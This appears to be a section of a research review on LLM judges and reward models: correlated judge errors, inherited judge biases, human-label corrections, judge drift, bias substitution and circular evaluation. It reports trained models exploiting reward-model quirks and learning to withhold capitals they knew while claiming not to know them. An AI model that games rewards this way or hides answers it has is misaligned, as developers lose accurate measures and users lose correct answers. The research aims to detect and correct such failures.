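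effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of judges is n when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 when their errors are identical (ρ = 1). As a panel grows, its effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with ρ = 0.4 can never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges.

Three studies from 2026 applied this formula: *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli), and *SynthAVE*, which is about labels for online shopping.

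| Study | Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
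| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs. Yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier models and small open models were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so mixing the two groups produced the most independent panel. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier models alone, but on a second dataset, about safety, it was more accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0.

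In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed all of its members. These figures combine all kinds of errors, so the judges in a panel with a high effective number could still share a particular quirk.

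*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how a shared weakness affects training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. The judges had no answer key, and the researchers made them strict because lenient judges taught the models to answer every question.

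The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. One judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions outside the training data, the trained model then refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of them, so it had learned to withhold the answers rather than forgotten them.

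A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models refused 85 and 95 percent of the capitals. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate looked much the same as after training with equally strict random rejections, so a developer tracking only those figures would have missed the loss.

The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89 percent of the questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day states. It worked better to drop the judge and reward each model for the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on. The models then refused only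 9 and 11 percent of the questions about former-state capitals.

Disagreement between judges on a panel can be more useful than their average score. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions. When trained on the average of scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, the model scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical test, below the 0.339 it reached with the best single judge. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. Like CREAM's check for agreement, this filter can remove a quirk that only one judge has, but not one that both share.

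### Correcting verdicts with human labels

Developers can use a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of AI verdicts by measuring the judge's error. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer in 70 percent of 20,000 pairs, and people would choose it in 55 percent. Replacing 1,000 of the AI verdicts with human ones lowers the overall figure only to about 69 percent. But if the developer has both kinds of verdict for those 1,000 pairs, they can measure the 15-point difference and subtract it from the judge's 70 percent to recover the human figure.

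The method that Xia and colleagues call debiased DPO applies this subtraction to the training error:

corrected error = error on all AI verdicts − (error on AI verdicts − error on human verdicts)

The terms in brackets use only the pairs that both people and the judge labelled. The method also gives more weight to human-labelled pairs whose answers resemble the answers in the judge-labelled pairs, because the two sets may come from different models. The method needs fewer human labels when the judge and people disagree less often.

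In the main tests, the researchers randomly reversed 40 percent of the original labels to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct label for 20 percent of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained models beat the starting model on film reviews and the reference answers on the other two tasks.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
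| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Random reversals weaken the signal without favouring any habit, so these results reveal little about quirks. Another test came closer, with Qwen3 1.7B as the biased judge and a larger Qwen3 model in place of people. The two agreed on only 62 percent of pairs. In dialogue, the correction raised the win rate from 72.3 to 79.1 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for training on the larger model's verdicts alone. However, both judges belong to the same model family, and the correction cannot remove a preference they share.

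In a loop, the human labels would also go out of date. The weighting works only if the human-labelled answers include some like those the model now writes. If offers of further help were rare when people labelled the pairs, a few pairs would have to represent thousands of later ones, and the estimate would become unstable. A developer would need new labels as these offers became more common.

Another approach is to correct the judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the version with the habit was always labeled worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the gap between how often models and people chose the habit fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step, without changing the judge, so that no single criterion earned a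 reward every time. On science questions, this raised the outside judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 percent, but the score still declined from its peak.

### How long a trained judge stays useful

A judge can become less accurate without changing, because the models it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to judge maths solutions, using three training methods on each. The judges compared pairs of solutions by the same model, one right and one wrong. The older models writing solutions solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems on a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50 percent.

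Judges trained on the older models' solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' solutions. Training on the newer solutions instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the older solutions changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

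Developers can update an old judge instead of training a new one each time. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on newer solutions, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on those solutions, and the third came within 3.3 points. This could also carry over the old judges' quirks, but the researchers did not test for that.

The new labels came from known answers, which do not exist for tone or formatting. If labels for these qualities came from the previous version of the judge, retraining would keep the judge up to date with the model's answers but also pass on that version's preferences.

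### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) with the most common correction, a length penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
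|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

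Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to several features that tend to occur together, and when one no longer raises the reward, training reinforces the others more strongly. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score the more confident answers higher. The experiment does not distinguish this from a simpler effect, in which shortening answers removes hedges and some of the reasoning whether or not the reward model favours confidence.

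Ordinary tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed collection of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from such a collection can show whether the correction worked. They constructed four cases that differed only in the model that training started from. All four had identical scores on the fixed answers, even when the score could use the true quality of every answer. After training, the correction had removed the bias in the first case, removed it but strengthened another in the second, made the model worse by replacing the bias with another in the third, and gone too far in the fourth.

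A published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. The correction also lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points when it picked the best of several solutions to school maths problems.

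The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Liu, Harrington and colleagues, for instance, found that a length penalty halved the length of their model's answers and slightly raised its score, but they did not report the model's confidence. The researchers recommend comparing models trained with and without the correction, from at least two starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

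In a feedback loop, the next judge could inherit the replacement habit. A developer who records only the original habit would see it shrink and conclude that the loop was under control. The matched pairs therefore have to cover several habits, including ones nobody has tried to correct. Even then, the replacement could be a habit that the pairs don't cover. The same risk applies when a developer removes a faulty reward, as OpenAI did after its models began mentioning goblins.

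### When training and testing share a judge

All of these checks fail if the judge that measures progress has the same quirk as the judge that trains the model, and a stronger loop then makes the apparent progress larger. Suppose that, in the runaway case in the first table, the third-generation judge compares its own generation's answers with the original model's, and the answers differ only in the habit. The new model would win about 81 percent of the time, although its answers are no better. It would win 57 percent of the time with the frozen first judge and 50 percent with a judge that lacks the quirk.

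In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), the computer scientist Laura Dietz describes a version of this problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines and systems that answer questions from documents. Dietz calls it a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers first show that an AI judge ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build similar judges into their systems to reorder search results or filter training data. The new systems produce what the judge rates as relevant, so they score highly partly because they resemble the judge. The earlier comparison with people no longer applies because it covered systems built without such judges.

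Reordering search results with an AI judge improves them according to human assessors too, and Dietz does not argue that developers should stop doing this. The problem arises when a similar judge also measures the improvement. She compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

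Dietz is pessimistic about most technical safeguards because developers can also build anything an evaluator uses into the system, for example by training it against a panel of judges or varied prompts. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter account of the same argument, adds that judges from different families still share pretraining data, which fits the correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues and Kohli measured. Dietz cites studies in which circular evaluation misled researchers, but she does not measure how quickly a whole field drifts.

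In the study by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both graded the answers on HealthBench and served as one of the judges in training. Their best method, which combined two judges, scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On a science test with an answer key, the gain was smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its only judge did worse on a sample of HealthBench than those trained with Gemini or DeepSeek, so the overlap did not guarantee a high score. But the HealthBench results cannot show how much of the larger gain came from matching the grader's preferences.

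Dietz proposes comparing the judge with new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. Old human labels are not enough, because developers can train on them once they are public. She also wants people to write the material used to check answers, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain, and to include facts that a model could not guess from the question. She acknowledges that this is becoming harder as models improve.
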